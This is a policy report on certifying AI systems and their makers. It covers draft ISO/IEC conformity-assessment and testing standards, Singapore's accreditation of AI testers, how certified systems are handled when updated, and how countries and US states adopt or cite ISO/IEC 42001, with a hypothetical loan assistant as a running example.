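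ISO/IEC 17065 is the general standard for firms that certify products. The certifier evaluates the product, and somebody who took no part in the evaluation decides whether to certify it. If the evaluation includes tests, the certifier has to meet the relevant parts of ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for laboratories. If it includes an audit of the maker's management system, ISO/IEC 17021-1 applies. ISO/IEC 17065 covers products of every kind, so a conformity assessment scheme has to specify what a loan assistant should achieve.

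Some private schemes, such as HITRUST's for AI security, already certify particular properties of AI systems. International guidance on designing these schemes is still in draft.

### A framework for scheme owners

The American standards body ANSI proposed the guidance, now numbered ISO/IEC 42007, in June 2024. The proposal form, ISO/IEC's *High-level framework and guidance for the development of conformity assessment schemes* (2024), argued that certification of organisations under ISO/IEC 42001 was well under way and that certifying AI systems was the next gap to fill. SC 42 agreed in October 2024 to develop the guidance jointly with ISO's committee on conformity assessment. National bodies began considering a committee draft in November 2025, and a draft international standard followed in August 2026. Germany took public comments on it until 3 November. Susanne Kuch of DAkkS, the German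 accreditation body, manages the project. DAkkS expects publication in late 2027.

Nobody will be able to certify an AI system against ISO/IEC 42007, because it offers guidance to scheme owners, the organisations that write and run certification schemes. These could be regulators, industry associations, consumer groups or certifiers. A scheme owner would still have to decide which AI systems the scheme covers, what it requires and how to test them. The working draft attached to the 2024 proposal also included planned advice for owners to check for existing schemes first, since a vendor that needs several overlapping certificates pays for each, and its customers may learn little from the extra ones.

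### Describing the object

Under ISO/IEC's 2024 draft, a scheme needs a process that identifies the AI system clearly and unambiguously. The scheme can name the systems it covers, or let vendors describe their own within set limits. For the loan assistant, a description that follows the draft might look like this:

| What to describe | Possible entry |
|---|---|
| Components | The language model, instructions, document reader and filters, each with a version number |
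| Intended use | Recommending approval or refusal of personal loans to adults in one country |
| Uses not covered | Mortgages, business loans and decisions without a loan officer |
| Inputs | Application forms, payslips and credit records from named sources |
| Outputs | A recommendation with reasons, shown only to loan officers |
| Life-cycle stage | In service |
| Properties assessed | Accuracy, fairness between men and women, and resistance to data leakage |

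The draft suggests that most of this could also appear on the certificate, along with an expiry date and any geographical or demographic limits. A buyer could then see at once that a certificate for personal loans does not cover mortgages.

The description is harder to write when a vendor sells the same assistant to 50 banks. Each bank connects the assistant to its own records and adds its own instructions, which results in 50 different applications. A certificate for the vendor's standard version would not cover the parts that differ, where many failures arise. Certifying every bank's version would cover those parts but could cost 50 times as much. The draft allows schemes to assess components separately, so a certifier could assess the vendor's parts once and each bank's connections locally, but somebody would still have to test whether the parts work together.

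A newer proposal, ISO/IEC's *Framework for describing AI systems as object of conformity assessment* (numbered 26741), would standardise how certifiers describe AI systems. According to the proposal, they currently use different structures, terms and levels of detail, which makes their results hard to compare. The standard would set minimum contents for the AI-specific part of a description, such as the system's boundaries, purpose and operating environment. Unlike the 2024 draft of ISO/IEC 42007, it would contain requirements.

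A common format would let a buyer comparing two certificates see how their boundaries differ. It would not settle where the boundary should be. One vendor might include the connection to the bank's credit records and another might leave it out, and both could follow the format.

### Four views on the role of ISO/IEC 42001

The 2024 draft introduced the term "joint certification" for a scheme that certifies both an AI system and, under ISO/IEC 42001, the organisation behind it. A drafting note recorded four reactions from conformity assessment specialists.

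Supporters considered the strongest basis for trust to be two certificates, one for the AI system and one for the organisation that develops, provides or uses it. A product certifier working under ISO/IEC 17065 would assess the system, and a management system certifier working under ISO/IEC 17021-1 and 42006 would assess the organisation.

Others thought the new label would confuse the market, because many product schemes already assess the maker's management system. For example, "type 5" certification in ISO/IEC 17067, the general guide to schemes, combines product tests with checks on the management system behind production. The drafters replied that such schemes may accept just a management system certificate, whereas joint certification would examine the relevant controls much more closely while evaluating the product. At the bank, an assessor would note that a control on testing exists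 and also use its records as evidence about the assistant.

Some commenters opposed relying on management systems at all and wanted schemes to concentrate on the AI system. Under a management system, an organisation sets its own objectives and assesses its own risks, so its standards may be lower than other people would accept.

The remaining objection was that the draft gave ISO/IEC 42001 too much prominence, particularly given the EU's AI Act and the European Commission's request for standards to support it, and that references to joint certification would make the framework less flexible. The drafters answered that the guidance also had to work in countries with no AI regulation, where the first schemes would probably be voluntary.

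The objection about self-chosen objectives is the most serious, because Bank A and Bank B could both be certified with different fairness thresholds. But it is only an objection to letting the management system set the threshold. Once a scheme has fixed the threshold at 0.90, an audit can still provide evidence that a one-off product test cannot, namely that the bank retests the assistant after each change and acts on the results.

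It is not publicly known how the 2026 draft resolved the disagreement. ISO/IEC's public abstract repeats the 2024 statement of scope and mentions neither joint certification nor ISO/IEC 42001. The draft on sale has 24 pages, down from 38 in the 2024 version, so the working group made substantial changes. The page count does not show whether the draft still includes joint certification.

### Requirements that a tester can measure

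The 2024 draft lists 25 candidate properties in a table, but the columns for descriptions, common controls, assessment methods and reference standards are all empty. That is normal for an early draft, but it shows how much work remained. Some commenters objected that evaluating a system for every property would "take forever", but the drafters expected schemes to select only a few.

To make one property measurable, a scheme owner has to settle several matters. "The assistant treats men and women fairly" could become:

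*Among applicants for personal loans in the past 12 months, the assistant's approval rates for men and women differ by no more than 5 percentage points, measured on at least 1,000 applicants of each sex.*

This requirement specifies the population, metric, threshold and minimum sample. It ignores differences in income and debt that might justify a larger gap, so critics can challenge it, but publishing it at least gives them specific terms to dispute.

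Thresholds could still be set for one type of system in one setting, even though IMDA and ISO/IEC 42001 both accept the objection to universal thresholds. In security certification under the Common Criteria, regulators and industry groups already write protection profiles, which are sets of security requirements for one type of product, such as firewalls. ISO/IEC's 2024 draft suggests that future standards for trustworthy AI could use profiles too. One might cover assistants for consumer lending, and another tools that summarise medical records. The draft also recommends that requirements refer to all relevant law where the system will operate, so a lending profile might need a different version for each country.

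Profiles help only if someone other than the vendor controls them. The Common Criteria also let a vendor obtain a certificate without following a profile, against security claims it wrote itself. An AI scheme that allowed this would have the same weakness as ISO/IEC 42001, but its certificate would look more like a finding about the product. Even an industry profile could be lenient if vendors wrote it without applicants or regulators. The draft's provisions for consulting interested parties therefore matter as much as its technical advice, but in 2024 the clause on consultation was only a note to adapt text from the general guide.

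### The ISO/IEC 42119 series

Two competent laboratories that test the same assistant against the same requirement should reach the same conclusion. SC 42 is developing the ISO/IEC 42119 series on how to test AI, but only part 2 had definitely been published by late 2026.

Part 2, ISO/IEC's *Overview of testing AI systems*, is a technical specification published in November 2025. It applies the existing software testing series ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 to AI. The tester identifies a system's risks and uses them to choose tests, which can cover the data, the model and the whole application. For the loan assistant, a risk of misread payslips would lead to tests of the document reader. Part 2 also warns that the "ground truth" in a test, meaning the label attached to each item of data, may not match reality. This can happen when the labels in a lending test are loan officers' past decisions.

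Part 3 covers three methods that complement testing: formal methods, which prove mathematically that a system has a property; simulation; and evaluation, which includes statistical analysis and benchmarking. A final draft, *Verification and validation analysis of AI systems* (ISO/IEC, 2025), went to a vote between July and September 2025, and ISO and the IEC then referred it back to the committee. They registered a second final draft for approval in February 2026.

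An annex to part 3 deals with calibration, meaning how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. Calibration also shows why naming a metric is not enough to make a test repeatable. Suppose the assistant estimates each applicant's chance of repaying. It gives 600 applicants a 95% chance, and 90% of them repay. It gives another 400 a 70% chance, and 74% repay. The expected calibration error weights the gap in each group by the group's size:

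0.6 × |0.95 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.70 − 0.74| = 0.046.

A second laboratory might put all 1,000 applicants in a single group. The average prediction is then 85% and the actual repayment rate is 83.6%, so the error is 0.014. Both laboratories calculated the metric correctly from the same predictions, but under a scheme with a limit of 0.03, the assistant would fail at the first laboratory and pass at the second. The scheme would have to specify the groups as well as the metric.

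Part 7 will give guidance on red teaming for all types of AI system, including how to plan and carry out an assessment and report the findings. ISO/IEC's *Red teaming* (2025) shows that the project entered the committee's work programme in April 2025.

Part 8 covers systems that take text prompts and produce text, and it draws on both benchmarking and red teaming. Singapore announced Part 8 as its own proposal in April 2026, when it hosted SC 42's plenary meeting, although the project record gives a start date of September 2025. A working group has prepared a draft. Like parts 2, 3 and 7, Part 8 will be a technical specification, which ISO and the IEC use when a subject is still developing or lacks enough agreement for a full international standard. A loan assistant that reads photographs of payslips or sends out decisions would be partly outside its scope.

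According to Enterprise Singapore, part 8 will make test results more reproducible and comparable. The proposal, ISO/IEC's *Quality assessment of prompt-based text-to-text systems that utilize generative AI*, has the same aim but excludes specific figures such as a minimum number of prompts. One laboratory could therefore use 50 prompts and another 5,000. If neither found a failure, the upper limit on the true failure rate under the rule of three would be about 6% for the first and 0.06% for the second. Leaving out the numbers makes part 8 usable in more settings, but a certification scheme would have to specify them.

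Benchmarking is easier to repeat than red teaming, because two red teams rarely try the same attacks. Under the proposal, the standard would treat the methods as complementary and describe the limitations of each. A scheme could use a benchmark to decide whether a system passes and require the vendor to fix anything serious that a red team finds. The benchmark would need some unpublished prompts, or vendors could tune their systems to it. MLCommons, the industry group whose benchmarks parts 2 and 3 cite as examples, is also contributing to part 8. It has relevant experience but also an interest in which benchmarks the standard favours.

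Two laboratories using identical methods can still disagree by chance. Suppose the assistant's true approval rates are 60% for men and 56% for women, and the limit on the gap is 5 points. Each laboratory tests its own random sample of 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The standard error of the measured gap is about 2.2 points, so each laboratory has roughly a one in three chance of measuring a gap above the limit. The chance that one laboratory passes the assistant and the other fails it is about 44%. With 20,000 applicants of each sex, the standard error falls to 0.5 points and the chance of disagreement to about 4%. The minimum sample of 1,000 in the example requirement above is therefore too small for a product whose gap is close to the limit.

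### Accrediting the testers

Singapore has begun to accredit AI testing firms before the standards for testing are complete. The AI Verify Foundation launched its AI Tester Accreditation Programme on 14 October 2026. The programme accredits firms but does not certify the AI systems they test. According to AsiaOne, the first five firms are AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. EDB's *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems* (2026) describes the programme as reportedly the first of its kind in Asia.

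AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* sets out the criteria for accrediting firms that test AI systems. The technical assessment checks the testing services a firm claims to offer against guidelines such as IMDA's Starter Kit. The company assessment covers the firm's track record, its commitment to doing business in Singapore, its finances, its capacity to do the work, and whether its declared business matches its abilities. Accreditation is free and lasts 12 months. The short period suits a field whose methods change quickly, because firms can be assessed against new criteria at each renewal.

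The Foundation says that accrediting a firm does not guarantee that the systems the firm tests are safe. The tests cover a defined set of risks at one point in time, and leave out emergent risks, differences between deployments, problems with connected third-party systems, and later updates. IMDA's Ng Cher Pong added that the programme recognises a firm only for specific competencies. The bank should therefore check that a firm's accreditation covers the test it wants, such as one for data leakage.

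Laboratory accreditation under ISO/IEC 17025 is the established alternative.

| | Singapore's programme | ISO/IEC 17025 accreditation |
|---|---|---|
| Accreditor | AI Verify Foundation | Usually a national accreditation body |
| Applicants | Firms offering technical tests of generative AI applications | Testing and calibration laboratories in any field |
| Basis | Guidelines such as the Starter Kit, and checks on the company | An international standard for competence, impartiality and consistent work |
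| Scope | Specific testing services | Specific tests or types of test |
| Acceptance abroad | No arrangement in the published terms | Mutual recognition among accreditation bodies in many countries |

ISO/IEC 17025 is stricter about measurement. A laboratory has to show that its methods suit their purpose, evaluate the uncertainty of its results, and compare them with those of other laboratories where possible. An accreditor could have five laboratories test the same version of the assistant on the same applications. If four reported gaps between 3.9 and 4.4 points and the fifth reported 7.8, the fifth would have to find out why its result differed.

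When a laboratory reports whether a product meets a requirement, the standard also calls for a decision rule, which states how the verdict takes uncertainty into account. For example, the rule might require the whole 95% confidence interval for the difference in approval rates to be below the 5-point limit. If a laboratory measures approval rates of 60% for one sex and 56% for the other, the assistant fails on a sample of 1,000 applicants of each sex, because the interval reaches 8.3 points. It passes on a sample of 20,000 of each, because the interval then ends just below 5 points. This rule protects applicants from an assistant that passes by chance, and it gives the vendor a reason to pay for a larger test.

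Neither kind of accreditation can make up for a poor requirement. A laboratory could measure the approval gap perfectly even though the scheme should have required a comparison of applicants with similar finances. ISO/IEC 17025 works best where accepted methods exist, and there are few for generative AI. Singapore's programme can start sooner because it uses current guidelines, and experience with the first firms may help establish which methods should become standards.

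The Foundation promotes AI testing, accredits the testers and may introduce them to customers. At least three of the first five firms had already contributed to its pilot or sandbox. That experience is relevant to their competence, but these ties also make independent checks on the accreditor more valuable. In the international system, accreditation bodies assess one another before they recognise each other's work. ISO/IEC's 2024 draft is less demanding, since it would also let a scheme accept a laboratory's own declaration that it meets ISO/IEC 17025.

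CREST, an international cybersecurity non-profit, offers a narrower programme. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* reports that CREST has opened accreditation for firms that test the security of generative AI, because conventional security testers may never have dealt with attacks such as prompt injection. The bank might do well to hire a CREST-accredited firm to test for data leakage, but the accreditation would not show that the firm can measure fairness.

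### When the certified system changes

A kettle stays much the same after it leaves the factory, but the vendor may change the loan assistant every few weeks. The 2024 draft of ISO/IEC 42007 included a clause on updates that contained no guidance. Its drafting note began "Not sure how to tackle this" and raised the questions of how far a developer could patch a certified system before it needed reassessment, and whether a certificate should last indefinitely unless the system became, for example, less robust or less secure.

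A Common Criteria certificate covers only the version of the product that the laboratory evaluated. When the vendor changes the product, it can submit an analysis of how the change affects security. If the certifier agrees that the change is minor, it extends the certificate to the new version without another full evaluation. A major change requires a re-evaluation, which can reuse earlier results.

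This works reasonably well when engineers can trace what a change affects. It is harder to apply to AI because a small edit can have wide effects. Replacing the assistant's language model might take only one line in a settings file but could change every recommendation. Adding a sentence to the instructions might fix one fault but make the assistant harsher on self-employed applicants. A scheme for AI would have to judge most changes by retesting the system rather than by the size of the edit.

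Fully reassessing the assistant after every model update would be too slow. If certification took nine months, as is typical under the Common Criteria, and the vendor replaced the model every four months, the certified model would have been replaced twice by the time the certificate arrived. The bank would have to choose between an outdated assistant with a certificate and a current one without. Delaying updates could also leave known security flaws unfixed.

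In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to medical devices in advance. A manufacturer normally needs a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law of December 2022 also allows the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the plan describes the intended changes, sets out how the manufacturer will develop and test them and what results they must achieve, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without another submission, as long as it follows the plan.

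A plan for the loan assistant might let the vendor retrain the document reader on new payslip formats. Before each release, the vendor would run a fixed set of tests and could proceed only if the approval gap stayed within 5 points and the reader's accuracy above a set minimum. Replacing the language model would fall outside the plan and require a new assessment.

The minimum should be an absolute figure or be set relative to the version the certifier originally tested. Suppose the reader was 95% accurate when certified, and the plan allows each update to be up to 1 percentage point worse than the previous version. Ten updates could each pass and still lower accuracy to 85%. A limit of 1 point below the certified version would keep accuracy at 94% or higher.

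A voluntary scheme would lack some of what makes the FDA's approach credible. The FDA requires manufacturers to report serious injuries, and it can inspect them and take legal action. A certifier can withdraw a certificate, but it may not learn that a vendor skipped its tests. To help detect this, the scheme could require the vendor to log every version and submit its test results, and an accredited laboratory could repeat a random sample of the tests.

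The assistant can also become unreliable when nobody has changed it. According to ISO/IEC's draft of part 3, the conditions in which a system operates may drift from its training data. If interest rates rose sharply, applicants who could once have afforded a loan might default, and the certified version would recommend too many approvals. An update rule would not catch this because there was no update. The plans for ISO/IEC 42007 mention both periodic and continuous surveillance. In a lending scheme, the bank could track repayments every month and a laboratory could repeat the main tests every year.

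The organisation that runs the system is responsible for much of this work, which is the best argument for joint certification. A product certifier cannot monitor every update and market shift, but an auditor can check whether the vendor and the bank do, provided that the scheme, not the bank, sets which results trigger a new assessment.

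## How countries adopt, adapt and cite ISO/IEC 42001

Schemes for certifying AI systems may be years away, but countries already use ISO/IEC 42001 in three ways. A national standards body can adopt it by publishing it as a national standard. A department can adapt it by putting some of its content into guidance. A legislature or public buyer can cite it in a law or contract. Adoption gives the bank a local edition of the standard, and adaptation gives it a shorter list of practices. A citation may affect the outcome if the state takes the bank to court.

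### The rules for each

National standards bodies follow ISO/IEC Guide 21, which recognises two kinds of adoption. An identical adoption, marked IDT, keeps the technical content, structure and wording of the international standard, though the national body may translate it, correct misprints or add a foreword. A modified adoption, marked MOD, contains technical changes that the national body must identify and explain. If a reader can't easily trace the changes, the national standard is "not equivalent" and doesn't count as an adoption.

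Whether a country adopts the standard identically or modifies it affects how useful a certificate is abroad. If the adoption is identical, anything that conforms to the national standard also conforms to the international one, and vice versa. Suppose a country modified ISO/IEC 42001 to make lenders publish their fairness thresholds. A bank certified there would still meet the international standard, because the change only adds a requirement, but a foreign bank with an ordinary certificate would need a further check to meet the national one. If the country had instead removed the internal audit requirement, its own banks would need a further check to meet the international standard.

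Guide 21 doesn't cover guidance written by government departments, so a department can take five ideas from ISO/IEC 42001, leave out the rest and describe the result as "aligned" with the standard. Departments also have a practical reason to write their own text, because standards bodies sell ISO/IEC 42001 and hold the copyright, whereas a department can give its guidance away.

The force of a citation depends on the law or contract that contains it. A law could require certification, tell firms to consider the standard, or offer a defence to those that follow it. Drafters also choose between a dated reference, such as ISO/IEC 42001:2023, which fixes the text, and an undated one, which normally means the latest edition. With an undated reference, a ballot of national standards bodies could change what is legally expected of firms without a vote in the legislature.

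### Why trade rules favour adoption

The World Trade Organization's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade distinguishes technical regulations, which are compulsory, from standards, which are voluntary. Under Article 2.4, a government that writes a technical regulation must base it on any relevant international standard, unless that standard would be ineffective or inappropriate. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows the international standard for a legitimate aim, such as safety, is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though another country can try to rebut this. A code annexed to the agreement gives national standards bodies a similar duty to base their standards on international ones.

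The commercial argument for identical adoption is that it can spare vendors repeated audits. If the vendor of the loan assistant sold in ten countries, each with its own AI management standard, and every initial audit took 7.5 auditor days, as in the bank's case, it would need 75 auditor days. If all ten countries adopted ISO/IEC 42001 unchanged, it could need only 7.5, provided that buyers accepted a certificate from abroad.

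The treaty puts less pressure on countries to adopt ISO/IEC 42001 than to adopt a standard on electrical plugs, because the treaty covers goods and the methods of producing them. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for organisations, many of which sell services, and separate WTO rules apply to services.

A country's adoption of ISO/IEC 42001 does not by itself make the standard compulsory. A bank in a country with its own edition can ignore it until a law, a regulator or a customer requires it.

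### Singapore's national editions

Singapore adopted ISO/IEC 42001:2023 unchanged as SS ISO/IEC 42001:2024 and set up accreditation for certifiers, while keeping AI Verify separate. Enterprise Singapore (EnterpriseSG), the national standards body, gave notice of the adoption in August 2024 (EnterpriseSG, 2024). IMDA lists the Singapore edition alongside national standards for information security and cloud outages.

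Singapore then opened accreditation to ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers on 17 February 2025, according to the Singapore Accreditation Council's *Launch of ISO/IEC 42001 Artificial Intelligence Management Systems Accreditation Programme* (2025). ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for certifiers, was still unpublished, so the council assessed applicants against the final draft and ISO/IEC 17021-1, and committed to switching to the published version. Singapore has since adopted ISO/IEC 42006 too, and the Singapore Standards eShop's *SS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) marks the national edition as identical.

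Enterprise Singapore manages the accreditation council, oversees the national standards programme and helps companies obtain certificates. It therefore promotes certification while also running the body that checks the certifiers. Mutual recognition with foreign accreditation bodies gives some protection against this potential conflict of interest.

The agency's reasons are largely about trade. EnterpriseSG's ten-year roadmap (2026) encourages companies to seek certification early, especially in fields such as AI, so that they can enter foreign markets sooner. Its example for ISO/IEC 42001 is WPH Digital, a Singaporean AI company that obtained its certificate in February 2026. WPH reports about 30% more enquiries about its AI business since then, with notable interest from Thailand and the Philippines. This is weak evidence of the certificate's effect, because the roadmap appeared only four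 months after WPH was certified, enquiries may not lead to sales, and demand for AI services may have been growing anyway.

Handshakes, a data company with ISO/IEC 27001 certification, found that a certificate may not let it charge more, but that lacking one can end a deal. Malaysian and Thai buyers in finance and the public sector often ask about such standards when they assess vendors. In this way, a voluntary standard can become nearly compulsory without a change in the law.

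Singapore is also promoting the use of AI standards among its neighbours, which would make a common certificate more valuable. It has agreed to work with the standards bodies of Vietnam and Indonesia on training. During SC 42's April 2026 meeting in Singapore, Enterprise Singapore and IMDA worked with ANSI, the American standards body, to run a workshop for Southeast Asian countries.

A bank in Singapore can use AI Verify, obtain an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, or do both or neither. Singapore could not have called its national edition identical to the international standard if it had added AI Verify's technical tests. Because the two are separate, Singapore can revise its testing framework at any time, and its certificates still mean the same as those issued elsewhere.

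### Editions in other countries

The other editions in the table also keep the international requirements.

| Country | National edition | Published | Relation to the international text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | SS ISO/IEC 42001:2024 | 2024 | Identical |
| Singapore | SS ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | 2025 | Identical |
| India | Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of ISO/IEC 42001 | 2024 | Identical |
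| Britain | BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025 | 2025 | British edition of the ISO text |
| Slovenia | National edition of ISO/IEC 42001:2023 | October 2025 | Direct adoption of the ISO text |
| Slovenia | SIST EN ISO/IEC 42001:2026 | May 2026 | Adoption through the European edition |

Slovenia adopted ISO/IEC 42001 directly in October 2025. Seven months later it published the European edition, because members of the European standards bodies have to publish every European standard nationally. The European edition has a different prefix but the same source text, the 2023 international standard.

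Australia, China and Japan also have national editions, numbered AS ISO/IEC 42001, GB/T 45081 and JIS Q 42001. A foreign buyer could easily fail to recognise the Chinese number on a certificate, so the IDT (identical) or MOD (modified) mark is more informative than the name.

A country can also accredit certifiers without a national edition of every standard involved. In India, NABCB uses a checklist based on the international ISO/IEC 42006. In Britain, BSI (2025) states that certifiers must now comply with the British edition of that standard to offer accredited certification. JASANZ, the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand, reports in *Celebrating out first AI Management System Accreditation* that Intertek SAI Global was the first certifier it accredited under a scheme based on ISO/IEC 42001.

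### Australia's guidance

Australia also adapted ISO/IEC 42001. In September 2024 its industry department published the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, which was government guidance despite its name. Its ten "guardrails" covered accountability, risk management, data and security, testing, human control, informing users, ways to challenge decisions, openness with suppliers and customers, record keeping, and consultation with the people affected.

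The department aligned the guardrails with ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's risk framework. The guardrails share much of the standard's substance: named people are responsible, the organisation assesses risks throughout a system's life, and it keeps records an outsider could check. The guardrail on challenging decisions is more direct than anything in Annex A, which has a control for reporting harmful effects but none that entitles a refused applicant to contest the refusal.

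The guidance left out certification and the statement of applicability. The first version was mainly for organisations that deploy AI, which often buy it from someone else and may never have run a formal management system. It gave them practices they could start using at once, but it also lets a company say it follows the guardrails without anyone having checked.

At the same time, the government proposed compulsory guardrails for high-risk AI. Nine were almost the same as the voluntary ones, but the tenth would have required a conformity assessment instead of consultation. The government evidently thought outside evidence would matter more if the duties became law. The compulsory guardrails did not go ahead, and the government's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied mainly on existing laws.

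In October 2025 the National AI Centre replaced the ten guardrails with six practices in its Guidance for AI Adoption. The practices are to decide who is accountable, understand the impacts, measure and manage the risks, share essential information, test and monitor, and maintain human control. The guidance has a short version for organisations starting out and a longer one for governance and technical staff. The centre wanted the guidance to be simpler to use, and extended it to cover developers. Neither edition set a pass mark for a system such as the loan assistant.

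### Britain's AI Management Essentials

In November 2024 Britain's former technology department, DSIT, opened a consultation on AI Management Essentials, a short self-assessment questionnaire for organisations that develop, provide or use AI. DSIT drew the questions from ISO/IEC 42001, NIST's framework and the EU's AI Act. It intended the questionnaire mainly for small and medium-sized firms, which found it hard to work out which of the many frameworks applied to them.

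Several of the draft's ten groups of questions follow ISO/IEC 42001 closely, including those on AI policy, impact assessment, risk assessment, data management and the reporting of problems. Others are narrower than the standard. For example, the fairness questions ask whether the organisation has defined fairness for systems that directly affect people, and whether it can detect unfair outcomes. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor would ask for the same evidence only if the bank had identified fairness as an objective or risk.

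DSIT dropped the external audit, so organisations would not receive a certificate. It also warned that completing the questionnaire would not demonstrate compliance with the frameworks it is based on. The planned tool would give each organisation a rating and recommendations for improvement. This may well be more useful than a certificate it can't afford to a ten-person company that has never listed its AI systems.

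DSIT also considered using the tool in government procurement. This would have changed its purpose and given firms more reason to hide weaknesses than they have when they use it for their own benefit. Public buyers would need to ask at least the winning bidder for the documents behind its answers, and the process would begin to resemble the audit that DSIT had left out.

### What Colorado enacted and then repealed

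American states have gone further by citing standards in statutes. Colorado's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) covered AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, important decisions about people, such as loan decisions. A firm using such a system would have needed a risk management programme that was "reasonable considering" NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognised framework. That other framework would have had to be "substantially equivalent to or more stringent than" the act's own requirements. Reasonableness would also have depended on the firm's size, its systems and the data it processed.

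Even with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, the bank would have needed an impact assessment every year and after substantial changes. The assessment would have had to include any metrics the bank used to evaluate the assistant. The bank would also have had to check each year that the assistant was not causing unlawful discrimination. If the bank had met these and the act's other duties, a court would have presumed that it had used reasonable care unless the state's attorney general proved otherwise.

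The act also gave an affirmative defence to a firm that discovered and fixed its own violation and otherwise complied with a listed framework. The firm had the burden of proof, according to IRMI, a publisher on insurance and risk. The first option in the defence joined NIST's framework "and" ISO/IEC 42001, whereas the section on risk programmes used "or". A bank relying on that option might therefore have had to prove compliance with both.

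No firm used these provisions, because Colorado delayed the act and then replaced it before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), on 14 May 2026. It mentions neither NIST's framework nor ISO/IEC 42001. According to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, the legislature removed the duty of care, the risk management programme, the annual impact assessments and the affirmative defences, mostly by adopting a working group's proposal nearly word for word.

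From 1 January 2027, the bank must tell applicants that it uses the assistant. Within 30 days of a refusal, it must explain in plain language what part the assistant played. The applicant can then ask to correct inaccurate data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision. That person must have the authority to override the decision, be trained for the review, consider the relevant evidence and "not default to the system output". If reviewers upheld 995 of 1,000 refusals, that would raise doubts about whether they were meeting the last requirement.

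Although an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has no legal effect of its own, the management system could still help the bank prove that it complied. The act requires the bank to keep adequate records, which may include version numbers and change logs, for three years, and a certified organisation should find these easier to produce.

Some details are still unsettled. On 6 October 2026, the attorney general's office issued revised draft rules and promised to concentrate enforcement on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this promise does not bind later decisions. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a legal challenge by x.AI could delay the law's start date.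 On 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, still gave that date as 1 January.

### The Texas defence

The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, gives narrow credit for following a framework. Among other things, it bans developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Unequal results alone are not enough to prove intent.

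A defendant avoids liability if it discovers the violation through an internal review and "substantially complies with" NIST's Generative AI Profile or "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework". The statute doesn't name ISO/IEC 42001. A firm could reasonably argue that the standard qualifies, since Colorado's legislature had listed it among such frameworks, but the firm would have to persuade a court.

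If a recruitment company's internal review found that an employee had set its AI tool to reject applicants over 60, the company could try to use the defence. In practice, it would have to show that its own review uncovered the problem and that it substantially complied with a recognised framework. The chapter doesn't define "substantially". A certificate whose scope included the tool would be good evidence of compliance, while one that covered only the payroll department would be nearly worthless.

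The company would not need any framework if it had found the same setting through red-teaming, through user feedback, or by following a state agency's guidelines. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* lists these as separate ways to qualify for the defence. A company that tests its system can therefore get the same protection as one with a documented review process, but only if the test reveals the violation.

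The bank might never need the defence in a discrimination case, because Texas treats a federally insured financial institution as complying with the ban if it obeys all state and federal banking laws. The defence matters more to other firms, which face penalties of $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that a court finds incurable. The attorney general must first notify the firm and give it 60 days to fix what it can.

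### Does a citation reward paperwork?

Critics can object that a law citing a management standard encourages firms to write policies instead of making their AI safer, and a Montana law is a good example. *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (Montana Code Annotated, 2025) requires an operator that lets AI control critical infrastructure to write a reasonable risk management policy that "considers guidance and standards in" NIST's framework, "ISO/IEC 4200" (apparently a misprint for 42001) or another recognised framework. The operator writes the policy after deploying the system, and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough.

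MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that the original bill would also have required operators to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. Legislators removed that duty but kept the policy requirement, so an electricity company could now have a carefully considered policy without being able to take back control of its network.

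Lawmakers largely lack agreed test thresholds to cite, because AI Verify and ISO/IEC 42001 both leave thresholds to the organisation. A legislature that wrote one into law would also have to choose the metric, and a bad choice could take years to correct. American federal guidelines on hiring did propose the four-fifths ratio in 1978, but as a rule of thumb.

A law can require testing even without thresholds. Montana's shutdown duty needed no fairness metric, because an inspector could check whether operators were able to switch off the AI's control. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to obtain a yearly independent bias audit and publish the ratios between groups. The city sets no pass mark, but job applicants can see the ratios.

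New York's experience also shows that such a duty can easily fail. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for their 2024 study *Null Compliance* and found published audits from only 18. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, so the researchers could not tell how many of the others were breaking it. Testing requirements need a clear scope and an enforcer, just as a management standard needs a competent auditor.

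Colorado's first act answered the objection better than either Montana's act or Colorado's replacement. It cited ISO/IEC 42001 as one guide to a reasonable programme, but added duties about particular systems, including the yearly check for discrimination. The legislature repealed the citation without substituting better tests. The privacy group EPIC complains in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that the new act drops many of the old one's safety and testing requirements. Refused applicants gain a clearer route to human review, but each case is reviewed separately, and a single case may not reveal a pattern of unfair refusals.

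Legislators could cite ISO/IEC 42001 for the organisation's procedures and separately require a specified test of each high-risk system, with the result and the firm's own threshold made public. The AIQI Consortium points out that laws such as the EU's AI Act already focus on individual systems.

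## Why the European Union wrote a separate standard

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, sets requirements for individual AI systems and for how the companies that supply them manage their work. ISO/IEC 42001 was an obvious candidate for the management requirements, but the European Commission requested a new standard, EN 18286, and gave it legal effect in October 2026.
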